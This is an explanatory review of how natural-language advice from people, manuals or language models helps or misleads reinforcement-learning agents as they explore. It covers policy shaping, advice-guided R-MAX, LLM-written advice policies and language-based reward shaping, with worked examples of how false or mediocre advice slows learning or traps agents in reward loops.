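# How natural-language advice speeds up or misleads reinforcement-learning agents exploring unknown environments

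## Exploration in reinforcement learning and the ways advice enters it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe as the problem of learning behaviour through trial and error in a dynamic environment. The learner is a program called the agent. It has no list of correct moves, so it acts, observes the result, collects rewards or penalties and adjusts. This can take millions of steps, some of which do damage. Researchers have therefore long tried to help the agent with advice in words about what to do, what to avoid or how its environment works.

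Suppose a player starts an unfamiliar video game without knowing what any of the coloured squares on the screen do, and an earlier player has left a note saying to avoid the green blocks. If green blocks kill, the note saves the player one or more lives. If they are harmless, a player who follows the note misses whatever the blocks offer, which might be nothing, a few points, or the only way to win. In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) gave a set of such games to people and to their own learning program. One person and one run of the program received a warning about green blocks that were in fact harmless. Both avoided the blocks completely for the first three episodes (an episode is one attempt at the game, from start to win or loss), while other players touched them about five times on average in the same episodes.

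### States, rewards and values

A state is the situation the agent is in, such as the position of every square on the screen. An action is a move it can make there, such as a step to the left. A reward is a number that the environment returns after an action. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl, 2017) uses a version of the arcade game Frogger in which the agent receives +100 for reaching the far side, −10 for dying and −1 for every other move. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. "Wait if a car is coming, otherwise go up" is a policy, and so is "go up nine times out of ten and wait the tenth".

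Most rewards come later than the actions that earn them, so the agent needs a way to weigh the future. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. The value of a state under a given policy is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect from there:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the same sum when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. In Frogger, a state one safe step from the far side has a high value, but stepping sideways under a car from that state has a low Q-value.

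Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses a column of three cells with an exit at each end to show what the discount factor does. Leaving by the bottom exit gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so an agent in the middle cell has no reason to prefer either direction, since neither gives an immediate reward. With γ = 1, delay doesn't reduce a reward's value, so the agent still has no reason to prefer either direction, because it can go up first and then turn round and collect the 1. With γ = 0.9, going down from the middle is worth 0.9 and going up first is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, so the agent has a reason to take the shorter route.

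At the start the agent knows none of these numbers. Q-learning, a standard method, corrects an estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the state the agent has just reached, the maximum runs over the actions available there, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and all estimates begin at 0. The first time the agent leaves by the bottom exit, the estimate for that last step rises to 0.5. The estimate for the step before it stays at 0 until a later visit, when it rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. Knowledge of the reward spreads backwards one step at a time, starting only after the agent has first stumbled on the exit.

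### Exploration and sparse reward

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value tends to stick with the first thing that worked. Exploration means choosing actions to learn about the environment and not only to collect reward now. In the simplest method, ε-greedy choice, the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the one that looks best. This is crude because it ignores how far apart the estimates are. In Murphy's comparison, with two actions and ε at 0.1, the worse-looking action gets a 5% chance whether the estimates are 4.9 and 5.1 or 1 and 9. Boltzmann exploration, which ties an action's probability to its estimate, gives that action a 45% chance in the first case and almost none in the second. A novelty bonus adds a reward for actions that the agent has seldom tried in a given state.

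Exploration gets much harder under sparse reward, where a reward arrives only at rare events such as finishing the task. If success takes ten particular moves in a row and each step offers four choices, an agent moving at random will find the sequence about once in a million attempts. Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, trained an agent on a small grid task in which it had to find a key, unlock a door, put the key down and fetch a box from the next room, with reward only at the end. Without advice, the agent's score stayed near zero throughout. With advice, it learned the task in most conditions, even after Kadkol and Wong had replaced one or two of the advised steps with random moves. Advice that is far from perfect can therefore be better than none, at least where an agent exploring alone finds no reward.

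### Instructions, advice and constraints

The language an agent receives can be instruction or advice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) separates work in which language is part of the task from work in which it only makes the task easier to learn, and *Select-to-Act* (2026) keeps the same division. "Go to the door on the far side of the room" is an instruction because it states the task, whereas "The key opens a door of its own colour" is advice because an agent could discover that by trying doors.

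A constraint, which rules out some behaviour, can be either an instruction or advice. If whoever runs the game counts touching a green block as a failure, "avoid the green blocks" is part of the instruction and cannot be false. If the sentence only reports someone's belief that green blocks kill, it is advice and may be wrong. The wording is the same in both cases, and an agent that cannot tell them apart does not know whether it is free to test the claim.

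Advice can name an action or describe the world. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) compare a guide on a mushroom walk who points out which mushroom to pick with a teacher who explains which colours are good and which are bad. (They call the guide's remark an instruction, but this report counts it as advice.) In their simulations, naming the action worked better when the learner faced only the immediate choice, while describing the mushrooms worked better when the learner would later forage alone, because a description also covers mushrooms the learner has not yet met.

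The adviser may be a person, a text such as a game manual or a wiki, or a language model, and each has its own weaknesses. People make mistakes. In the study by Colas and colleagues, 11% of the messages that players wrote for their successors contained errors. With a manual, the difficulty is more in finding the relevant passage and working out which objects on the screen it refers to. Language models are cheap and flexible advisers. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) points out that they can suggest actions, subgoals, rewards or plans. But some of the advice that Kadkol and Wong got from a language model sent the agent round in circles or made it alternate between the same few moves.

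### Four entry points

To have any effect, advice must change something in the learning process, and there are four places where it can do so.

An agent can use advice to choose which actions to try. Harrison and colleagues multiply the agent's probability for each action by a probability derived from language, then rescale the results, so the agent mostly tries actions that are likely under both. The agent still learns about those actions from the game's own rewards.

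Advice can also become an added reward. A program judges whether the agent's behaviour fits the text, then adds a bonus to the environment's reward or subtracts a penalty from it. Adding rewards to speed up learning is called reward shaping.

The text can also be an extra input to the policy, alongside the image of the game, so that the agent learns how to use it during training. Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2022) do this in *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* with hints such as "open the blue door". They keep the hints separate from the task description because the agent must eventually do the task without them.

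Finally, the agent can treat advice as evidence about the rules. It considers several theories of how the game works and evaluates each by how likely a person would be to write that advice if the theory were true.

*Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) instead sorts methods by whether advice alters the reward, the value estimates, the policy or individual decisions. This scheme handles proposals and rewards well but has no separate stage for beliefs about the rules.

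The same false advice harms an agent in different ways depending on where it enters the learning process. Suppose every green block is worth 1 point, but the agent is warned to avoid green blocks.

- As a proposal, the warning makes the agent step on green less often. When it does so anyway it collects its point and its estimate improves, so the harm lasts only as long as the proposal keeps its weight.
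- As an added penalty of 2, the warning alters the reward itself. Touching a block now brings minus 1, further touches confirm the loss, and an agent that learns perfectly from these rewards will learn to stay away.
- As an extra input, the warning does as much harm as earlier training allows. A policy that has met only true warnings will probably obey this one, while a policy that has met many useless ones may have learned to ignore it.
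- As evidence, the warning raises the probability of the theory that green kills. One harmless touch would count heavily against that theory, but an agent that plans by its best theory has little reason to make the touch.

### Three benefits and two measures

Good advice can help an agent learn faster, avoid harmful events while it learns, or end up with a better policy. An agent can improve in one of these ways and get worse in another. For example, a player who avoids anything green may die less often than other players but never win.

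Kadkol and Wong found that bad advice can slow an agent's learning without much affecting its eventual score, but that this depends on the task. They wrote bad, good and best advice by hand to imitate the range of quality they had seen from a language model. On two easy tasks, reaching a goal square and unlocking a door, agents with all three grades of advice reached similar scores within a million steps. On the task with the key and the box, the agent with bad advice levelled off near 0.1, while the agents with better advice started at around 0.3 to 0.4 and kept improving. The agent with bad advice might have caught up in a much longer run, but anyone limited to a fixed number of training steps would be left with a worse agent.

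Advice is misleading when the agent learns more slowly, takes more damage or ends up worse than it would have without it. False advice isn't always misleading, since a wrong remark about an irrelevant object may do no harm. Advice also doesn't have to be badly wrong to mislead. Shihab and colleagues found that agents that consulted a small language model at every step did worse than agents that never consulted it, because the model's mediocre suggestions kept overriding a policy that was already improving.

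Two measures recur in the experiments, and neither directly counts how often the agent dies. The success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent completes the task. Watkins and colleagues measure it after training, without the coach, so it reflects the final policy. The area under the learning curve is performance summed over all of training, often rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It rises with both faster learning and better final results, so the area alone doesn't show which of the two produced it. An agent that reaches 60% success immediately and never improves has an area of 0.6, and so does one that fails for the first 40% of training and succeeds every time after that, though most people would want the second agent.

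### From the Advice Taker to language models

The idea of teaching a machine by telling it things dates back at least to 1959, when, as Najar and Chetouani recount, John McCarthy described an "Advice Taker". They also describe how, around 1980, Hayes-Roth and colleagues worked out the steps from receiving advice to judging its value, with a card-playing program that took advice as LISP code. Advice entered reinforcement learning in the 1990s, when Clouse and Utgoff rewarded a learner for actions a teacher had proposed and Maclin and Shavlik let people write if-then rules for the agent. In 2004 Kuhlmann and colleagues let people give advice in a restricted form of English, which a parser turned into rules for simulated soccer. Harrison and colleagues used a translation network to connect descriptions of play with situations and actions, and *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) combined a person's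 verbal commands, such as "move left", with the agent's own learning. Luketina and colleagues observed in 2019 that most work on language in reinforcement learning still relied on artificial sentences from simple templates. Since then, language models have begun to write the advice themselves. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the agent is a language model that writes a short strategy in words and then chooses an action to fit it. Kadkol and Wong had the model Claude Sonnet 5.5 write complete advice programs from task descriptions. The simplest task needed no corrections, and the longest took about six rounds in which the researchers watched the program fail and told the model in plain language what had gone wrong.

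## Advice that proposes which actions to try

An agent learns only about the actions it takes, and advice that proposes actions changes which ones it tries. The environment's rewards still correct the agent's estimates, so the agent loses only some time and perhaps a life by following a single bad suggestion. Advice has a larger effect on what the agent gets to see, since a good suggestion can lead it to a reward it would hardly ever have reached alone, and a bad one can keep it away from that reward for a very long time.

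### Ten moves in a row

The earlier task requires ten correct moves in a row, with four actions to choose from at each step. If one wrong move ends the attempt, an agent moving at random succeeds with probability 0.25¹⁰, or about 1 in a million.

The agent could instead toss a coin before every step, following the advice on heads and moving at random on tails. If the advice is always correct, the chance of a right move is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.625, and the chance of ten in a row is 0.625¹⁰, about 1 in 110. If the advice is always wrong, the agent can move correctly only on its random steps, so its chance per move drops to 0.125. Its chance of ten in a row is then 0.125¹⁰, about a thousandth of the chance with purely random moves.

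Most advice falls in between. Each wrong suggestion among the ten divides the chance of success by five, because 0.625 is five times 0.125.

| Advice, followed on half of the steps | Chance of success per attempt |
|---|---|
| All ten suggestions right | 1 in 110 |
| One wrong | 1 in 550 |
| Five wrong | 1 in 340,000 |
| No advice, every step random | 1 in 1 million |
| Six wrong | 1 in 1.7 million |
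| All ten wrong | 1 in 1.1 billion |

The advice can be wrong about half of the moves and still be better than no advice, but only because the agent ignores it half the time. An agent that followed it on every step would always succeed if all ten suggestions were right and never succeed if even one was wrong. In real tasks, an agent can usually make some wrong moves and still succeed, which makes both the gain and the loss smaller. The calculation also covers only the period before the first success, after which the agent begins to have useful estimates of its own.

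To use those estimates, the agent must take the action with the highest Q-value on some steps. In Kadkol and Wong's method, it does so with probability 1 − ε, follows the advice with probability ε/2, and moves at random with probability ε/2. They lower ε from 0.5 to 0.05 over the first fifth of training, so the share of steps that follow the advice falls from a quarter to one in forty. The schedule is the same for good and bad advice.

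The adviser can also control the random part of exploration. In *LLM-Explorer* (2025), one language model summarises how the last episode went, and a second assigns each action a probability. These probabilities guide the agent's exploration for the next few episodes. *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (2025) instead gives the suggestion to the policy as an input, which the policy can learn to ignore.

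### Policy shaping

Policy shaping doesn't hand whole steps to the adviser. It is the method, already mentioned for Frogger, of multiplying the agent's and the adviser's probabilities for each action and rescaling:

P(a) = P_agent(a) × P_adviser(a) / Σ P_agent(a′) × P_adviser(a′)

Suppose the agent is unsure and gives four actions probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, while the adviser gives the last one 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. Multiplying the two probabilities for each action and rescaling the results to sum to 1 raises the last action from 0.1 to 0.44. Suppose that later the agent has strong evidence for the first action and gives it 0.97, with 0.01 for each of the rest. The same advice now raises the last action only to about 0.07. The adviser's influence shrinks as the agent's evidence grows, without a preset schedule for reducing it. But if the adviser gives an action a probability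 of zero, it stays at zero whatever probability the agent gives it, so the agent never tries the action and can't collect the evidence that would prove the adviser wrong.

The method comes from Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, where the human input was simpler than a sentence. A teacher watches the agent and labels some of its actions "right" or "wrong". Griffith and colleagues assume that each label is correct with probability C. If an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the labels on that action alone give it this probability of being a best action:

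C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If C, the probability that a label is correct, is 0.8, two "right" labels give a 0.94 probability that the action is right. With C at 0.55 that probability is only 0.60, and at 0.5 the labels carry no information. Griffith and colleagues calculate the adviser's probabilities by combining the labels on all the actions in a state, assuming that only one of them is best.

The experiments compared policy shaping with three other ways of using the same labels, on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher. One of these, Control Sharing, follows either the teacher's preferred action or the agent's own choice at each step, whereas policy shaping uses both sources by multiplying their action probabilities. Policy shaping learned fastest when the labels were complete and correct. Control Sharing did worse than an agent without labels in three of the eight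 test conditions, and worst of all in Pac-Man when only 55% of the labels were correct. In that condition, policy shaping performed about as well as the unaided agent.

The comparison somewhat favours policy shaping. Griffith and colleagues gave it the true value of C, but they tuned the other methods for perfect labels and kept those settings when the labels got worse. C isn't known for a real teacher, though an adviser can state how sure they are of each opinion, as in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025).

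### From labels to sentences in Frogger

A label covers only one action in one state, but a sentence such as "I am dodging the obstacle that is coming up beside me" can apply on maps that the teacher has never seen. Harrison and colleagues used this in their version of Frogger. They trained a translation network on descriptions of play from a single map, each paired with the action and the three-by-three patch of squares around the frog. The network learned to reconstruct the action and the patch from the words. When the agent meets a new situation, the program finds the stored sentence that best fits the current patch together with some possible action. The network's output for that sentence supplies the adviser's probabilities.

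These probabilities don't change with experience, so Harrison and colleagues gradually reduced their influence. A temperature setting starts low, which concentrates the probability on the suggested action, and rises during training until all actions have nearly the same probability. Multiplying by nearly equal probabilities barely changes which actions the agent prefers, so it ends up relying on its own Q-values.

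The test used three new maps, where the chance of an obstacle on each space was 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on the map. The agents with language learned faster than an unaided Q-learning agent on all three. They also beat an agent that had the recorded actions without the words, so the sentences helped carry the advice over to new maps. On the 50% map, in a version where one action in five misfired, only the agents with language settled on a good policy within 25,000 episodes.

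The teachers were programs that built sentences from a grammar based on human descriptions. They used the wrong grammar rule 20% of the time in one training set and 40% in the other. When actions always worked as intended, the agent with the less accurate teachers did better on two of the three maps. Harrison and colleagues suspect that the extra noise kept the network from fitting its training sentences too closely.

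That explanation is plausible for random errors, which partly cancel across some 1,400 examples. A teacher who always mixed up left and right would teach the network a consistent error, but the study did not test one. Its graphs also show the best results from several temperature schedules, so someone choosing a schedule in advance might see a smaller gain.

### Advice that sets the order of exploration

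Random steps can free an agent from bad advice, but how long that takes is a matter of luck. *Advice-Based Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that, given enough time, always finds the best policy whatever the advice, provided that the environment is deterministic (the same action in the same state always has the same result).

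They started with R-MAX, an algorithm that models the environment as a table of what each action does in each state. At first R-MAX marks every combination of state and action as unknown and assumes that each one gives the highest possible reward. Planning with this table therefore leads the agent to the nearest unknown combination. It tries that action, records the result and moves on to the next.

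In this study, Toro Icarte and colleagues wrote the advice in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually", rather than in free text. For example, "Get the key and then go to the door" becomes a formula meaning "eventually at the key, and after that eventually at the door".

1. A program converts the formula into small diagrams that keep track of progress, for example "no key yet", "key reached" and "door reached".
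2. For each unknown action, the agent estimates how many steps would remain to the next stage. On the grid, this is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the object, ignoring walls.
3. The agent flags any action that it expects to break the advice, such as a step onto a nail after "always avoid nails".
4. It heads for the unflagged unknown action with the lowest estimate. If it can reach only flagged ones, it tries those.
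5. It records the result in its table and plans again.

Bad advice cannot stop this agent from converging, because in the fourth step the agent keeps trying unknown actions as long as it can reach any. The advice only changes the order in which it tries them. In a deterministic environment, one try is enough to learn exactly what an action does, and since the number of states and actions is finite, the agent eventually runs out of unknown actions it can reach. Its table is then correct for everything it can reach, and it can compute the best policy from the table.

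The guarantee depends on the agent trying everything, including actions that hurt it, so the advice "avoid holes" delays falls but does not prevent them. The proof also gives no estimate of how long "eventually" is, and it does not cover environments with an element of chance. Toro Icarte and colleagues expect a near-optimal result in those environments but leave the question open.

The agent was tested on a 25 × 50 grid with a key, a locked door and nails. It lost 1 point for each move and 10 for stepping onto a nail, and gained 1,000 for reaching the door with the key. One piece of advice, "go to every nail", was deliberately misleading. With this advice, the agent did badly at first but still converged to the best policy, as the proof guarantees.

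With good advice ("get the key" or "get the key and then go to the door"), the agent found a working policy well before the agent without advice did, but it unexpectedly took longer to reach the best policy. Ordinary R-MAX tries whatever is nearest, which is an efficient way to complete the table. The advised agent crossed the map to the key and left many nearby squares for later. Its early route to the door was short but ran over nails, which the advice hadn't mentioned. Which agent did better depends on whether one needs a decent policy soon or the best policy as early as possible.

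On harder maps, advice mattered much more than R-MAX's guarantee of finding the best policy given enough time. Toro Icarte and colleagues generated ten maps, each with four rooms in a row and scattered nails, walls and holes. An agent that fell into a hole lost 1,000 points, and the episode ended. In 50,000 training steps, the agent without advice never reached the last door. Advice to collect the keys and go to the doors was not enough either, because the agent always fell into a hole on the way. Advice to avoid nails and holes helped more, and combining the two worked best.

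This leaves out the difficulties of language. The formulas had exact meanings, and the agent already knew where every object was and roughly how to get there. An agent working from English sentences would also have to cope with misreading them.

### Replacing parts of the advice with random moves

The study by Kadkol and Wong is closer to current practice because a language model wrote the advice. The model used RLang, a language for giving knowledge to learning agents, to write a list of conditions and actions: if the key is straight ahead, pick it up; if the agent has the key and the door is still locked, go to the door. This list is a complete advice policy that a program can run without any learning.

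Kadkol and Wong studied which mistakes in such a policy matter. Mistakes in a language model's advice are hard to isolate because many rules interact, so they started from a version that solved the key-and-box task perfectly and damaged it in a controlled way. The policy has eight sub-skills, from finding the key to picking up the box. They replaced five of these with random actions, first one at a time and then in every possible pair. For each damaged policy, they measured how well it did alone and how well an agent learned with its help.

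Four of the five single replacements show the range:

| Sub-skill replaced by random moves | Return of the advice alone | Learning with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the key | about 0.88 | about 0.9 within roughly 0.5 million steps |
| Unlocking the door | about 0.88 | about 0.9 within roughly 0.5 million steps |
| Going to the door | about 0.56 | similar, after a short delay |
| Finding the box | about 0.2 | much slower, comparable only near the end of training |

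Random moves did little harm to picking up the key or unlocking the door, because an agent next to a key will soon pick it up by chance. Finding the box takes a long run of moves in the right direction, which random moves seldom produce. In the two cases where the advice alone did poorly, the agent eventually outperformed its adviser. With two sub-skills replaced, most agents still reached a high return within 1 to 1.5 million steps. The slowest agent, whose advice proposed random moves on the way to both the door and the box, levelled off at a return of around 0.6, still far above the unaided agent.

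These agents followed suggestions during training and also started with a network that Kadkol and Wong had prepared from the advice. The method of preparation made a large difference.

In the first method, the network trains on the actions that the advice policy took in its successful episodes. It learns to rate those actions highly, so the agent begins by copying the advice, including its mistakes. With the damaged policies, these agents started well, but their returns fell to nearly zero between 0.5 and 1 million steps. In the runs with one damaged sub-skill, returns had recovered only to between 0.4 and 0.7 by 2 million steps. Kadkol and Wong attribute the drop to new experience overwriting the copied behaviour before the agent had learned to make up for the missing sub-skill.

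In the second method, the network learns only which states are promising. Kadkol and Wong first train an imitator of the advice policy that sees just what the agent will see. They run the imitator, record what it earned from each point onwards, and fit a value to each situation, using failed episodes as well as successful ones. Every action in a situation then starts with that same value:

Q(o, a) = V(o) for every action a

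Here o is the agent's observation, which covers only part of the grid. The agent begins with no preference among actions, and its returns start near zero. But it can tell that holding the key is better than not holding it, and it is free to find its own way to get the key. These agents did not collapse, and most of those with one damaged sub-skill reached about 0.9 within 0.5 million steps. The figures in the table come from this method.

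The contrast suggests that flawed advice is safer as a guide to good situations than as a set of moves to copy. But the comparison doesn't isolate that difference, because only the second method keeps failed episodes and the two methods calculate their learning targets differently. The experiment also didn't include an agent that started from scratch and used the advice only for its exploratory steps, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from proposing actions during training and how much from the head start.

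The damage was also mild, because a sub-skill that acts at random is still right some of the time and does not steer the agent anywhere in particular. In the ten-move task, replacing one correct suggestion with a random one cuts the chance of success from 1 in 110 to 1 in 275, whereas replacing it with one that is always wrong cuts it to 1 in 550. Consistent errors can do more harm than that on a real task, for instance by sending the agent to the wrong room every time. A situation could then look unpromising only because the adviser always mishandled it, and the agent would learn that false judgement through the second method. Kadkol and Wong's hand-written "bad" advice did have consistent faults, such as trying the door before fetching the key, but they tested it only with the copying method. No one has yet tested whether learning from promising states also protects an agent from an adviser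 who is consistently wrong.

### How long to follow a suggestion

Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2017) tested consistently wrong advice in *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*. Their agent played a version of Mario Bros. and took advice that linked an object to an action, such as "jump right" for a coin. People seldom say how far away the coin should be, so the agent tried the advice in every position where it met the object. In each new position, it followed the advice a fixed number of times, 25 in their example, except when exploring at random. After that it dropped the advice and relied on its learned Q-values, which still favoured jumping right if that had earned reward in that position.

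Five people gave advice, and one of the researchers added adversarial advice meant to earn as little reward as possible. After 400 rounds of learning, Mario fell into about 16% of the chasms he met with the best advice. With adversarial advice he fell into 34%, the same as with no advice. The trial period limited the harm to early training.

When a coin was up and to the right of Mario, the agent recovered more slowly from mediocre advice than from adversarial advice. Following adversarial advice soon brings penalties, so almost any other action looks better. Mediocre advice leads to some reward, so few actions can beat it, and an agent that explores at random may take a long time to find one. This result comes from a single situation in one game, but the mechanism should apply wherever an agent mostly repeats actions that have earned reward so far.

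The study also shows that advice can be misread or left out before it reaches the agent. Krening and colleagues used software that rates the sentiment of a sentence to separate advice from warnings. It rated "There are holes in the ground you should jump over" as negative, which would have turned good advice into a warning against jumping. Rating the clauses of negative sentences separately raised the accuracy on free explanations from 56% to 83%. Chasms were the main cause of death, but none of the five people mentioned them when explaining the game in their own words. All five gave advice about chasms once they had a form that listed the objects. The learning results come from those forms, so they include no errors from interpreting sentences.

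*Newtonian Action Advice* keeps each suggestion until a person replaces it. If someone says "right", the agent goes right for a set number of steps and stores the suggestion for every state it passes through. In one rescue task, two commands, "down" and "right", each lasting five steps, led the agent along the shortest path from the first episode on.

Making each suggestion last several steps can also entrench a mistake. When a simulated teacher gave advice on 20% of the steps and each suggestion lasted five steps, the agent did better at first than one whose suggestions lasted a single step, but then learned a worse policy. It had stored directions for states beside a wall, where they made no sense, and it kept walking into the wall. The paper says a human teacher would probably have noticed and corrected this. Sometimes taking random steps instead of following advice can protect an agent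 from bad advice, but the paper advises against it because people found it frustrating when the agent seemed to disregard them.

When the adviser is a language model, frustration is not a concern, but the agent still has to settle how much advice to follow. Shihab and colleagues found that their agents did worse when they consulted a model at every step. Cutting the number of consultations from about 3,400 to about 75 over 60 episodes produced a small gain on one of two tasks. Their program decided when to consult the model by estimating how useful each answer would be. Making the same number of consultations early on worked about as well, so the gain seems to have come more from consulting the model less often than from choosing the right moments.

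### The ladder rule

In each of these cases, the agent could still learn the true value of a suggested action by trying it. Advice that directly changes the agent's value estimates can remove this protection. Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, found an example in the Atari game Kangaroo, in which a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her child. They had removed the enemies, and the agent could learn the game well without help. They then added a seemingly harmless rule that the agent should go up whenever it is on a ladder. To make the agent follow it, they raised the Q-value of going up on a ladder.

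The agent began climbing down ladders so that it could climb up them again. Q-learning passes values backwards, so an inflated value for climbing also raises the value of getting onto a ladder. Suppose walking from the top of the ladder to the child is worth 10, and the rule has raised the value of climbing the ladder to 12. With γ at 0.9, the agent values stepping back down onto the ladder at 0.9 × 12, or 10.8, so it prefers this to finishing the game. Experience would normally correct the inflated value, but it can't if the rule raises it again on every visit.

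Golivand and colleagues checked the learned policies against three rules for good play that a language model had written. The ladder advice did not increase the number of rules the agent satisfied. The agent satisfied all three with no advice and with the advice alone, but only two when the researchers combined the advice with extra rewards. With an enemy monkey in the game, it satisfied one rule out of four under all of these conditions.

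Their own method, in which the agent asks an expert about the states where it is least certain, did better with the monkey present. The agent satisfied three of the four rules when the expert named only an action, and all four when the expert also named the conditions that made the action right. This method also raises the Q-values of advised actions, so raising them does not always trap the agent in a loop.

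## Advice turned into extra rewards

A program that turns advice into rewards usually adds them to the environment's own rewards and gives the agent only the total. The agent therefore can't check the advice against the environment, as it can when the advice suggests an action.

Extra rewards for following advice can fill the long gaps between a game's own rewards. An agent advised to go down a ladder, jump to a rope and fetch a key can be rewarded at the ladder and the rope, long before the game itself gives any reward.

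### From a sentence to a number

To pay such rewards, a program has to decide how well the agent's behaviour fits the text. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, describe the usual steps for a simulated robot arm:

1. One neural network turns the text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a second network does the same for an image of the scene. CLIP, a widely used pair of such networks, learned from captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption vectors that point in similar directions.
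2. The program compares the text vector u with the image vector v. Their cosine similarity, (u · v) / (|u| |v|), is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
3. The program multiplies this score by a weight, 0.05 in most of their experiments, and adds the result to the environment's reward.

Other versions score a short sequence of images instead of a single image, or train a classifier to estimate the probability that text and behaviour match. The text can be advice, such as one step of a walkthrough, or the instruction itself, such as "Open a drawer". The program scores both the same way, so we can also learn something about advice from experiments with instructions.

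The score is a matter of degree, which causes much of the trouble. *A Reminder of its Brittleness* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2023) gives the example "cut down the tree", which names an action and an object. An agent that cuts something else, or walks up to the tree and does nothing, matches half of the sentence and may get part of the reward. An added reward for behaviour that did not do what the text asked is called a false positive reward, and a false negative is when the agent does what the text asked but gets no added reward.

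### When loitering beats the goal

A small false reward can outweigh a large true one if the agent can collect it again and again. Suppose the discount factor is 0.95 and a goal worth 1 is 20 steps away. Its value now is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. Suppose also that the program wrongly pays 0.1 at every step the agent spends near a certain ladder. Staying there for ever is worth

0.1 + 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.95² + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.95) = 2

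This is more than five times the value of the goal, and four steps of staying at the ladder are already worth 0.37. The goal would become the better choice only if the false reward fell below about 0.018 per step. More training doesn't help, because an agent that learns perfectly from these rewards will stay at the ladder.

With a cap on the added reward, staying at the ladder forever is no longer the best plan. If the program stops adding reward after a total of 2.0, the best plan is to loiter there for 20 steps and then walk to the goal. But an agent that has never reached the goal has found reward only at the ladder, and it may spend much of its training there before it finds anything better.

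### Rewards that cancel around a loop

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to add rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is a guess at how promising the state is. The agent then receives this extra reward for moving from state s to state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The extra reward therefore depends on the change in potential, and the agent pays back what it gained if it retreats. Over a whole route from s₀ to s_T, the discounted extras add up to

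[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In the sum of the extra rewards, every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. If the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever route the agent takes. The extra rewards therefore shift the value of every policy from a given state by the same amount, so the policy that was best without them is still best.

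Suppose the floor has potential 0 and the ladder has potential 1, with γ at 0.95. Stepping onto the ladder gives an extra reward of 0.95. Stepping off gives −1, which is worth −0.95 after one step of discounting, so the two rewards cancel. Standing still on the ladder gives −0.05 per step. A plain bonus for reaching the ladder would be added on every visit, which would encourage an agent to repeat the same loop as the kangaroo on its ladders.

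The proof shows that the best policy stays the same, but the agent still has to find it, which can take a long time. In Q-learning, adding F has the same effect on behaviour as leaving the rewards alone and starting every estimate Q(s, a) at Φ(s), because the potentials cancel in the update rule. Potential-based rewards therefore act like initial estimates, much like those Kadkol and Wong gave their agents when they started every action in a situation at the same value. If the highest potential is at the bottom of a pit, the agent initially rates the pit highest and may run out of training time before it has made enough visits to correct that estimate.

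Many systems don't use this form. The cosine-similarity method gives the agent the score itself as a reward at each step, rather than the change in score, so the agent can keep collecting reward by staying in a place that scores well.

### Where added rewards have helped

Two studies make a good case for basing rewards on language. In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) let an agent practise before it had any task. In their method, ELLM, a program describes the agent's situation in words and a language model suggests sensible goals. The agent earns a reward when a description of what it has just done closely matches a suggestion. The researchers tested ELLM in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, and in Housekeep, a simulation in which a robot tidies a house. During practice, ELLM agents covered more of the behaviours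 that people would consider useful than agents without the suggestions. On later tasks, they usually did as well or better.

ELLM tolerates some bad suggestions. If the language model suggests an impossible goal, the agent never earns the reward for it, so the suggestion does little harm. This holds only if the program accurately matches the agent's behaviour to the goals, which was relatively easy here because the descriptions came from the game's internal records.

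In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*, Mu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) based the novelty bonus on language descriptions, so that the agent earned more for reaching a situation that needed a new description. An ordinary novelty bonus rewards any unfamiliar state, including a familiar room in which one object has moved by a square. They adapted two existing exploration methods in this way and tested them on 13 tasks in MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds with keys and doors, and MiniHack, which builds on the dungeon game NetHack. The language versions outperformed the same methods without language by 47% to 85%.

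That comparison was with agents that already explored well, so a weak baseline is unlikely to explain the gain. But the descriptions were accurate, and they showed the agent which differences between states matter rather than what to do. The study therefore provides little evidence about wrong advice, or about advice that a program has to match with camera images.

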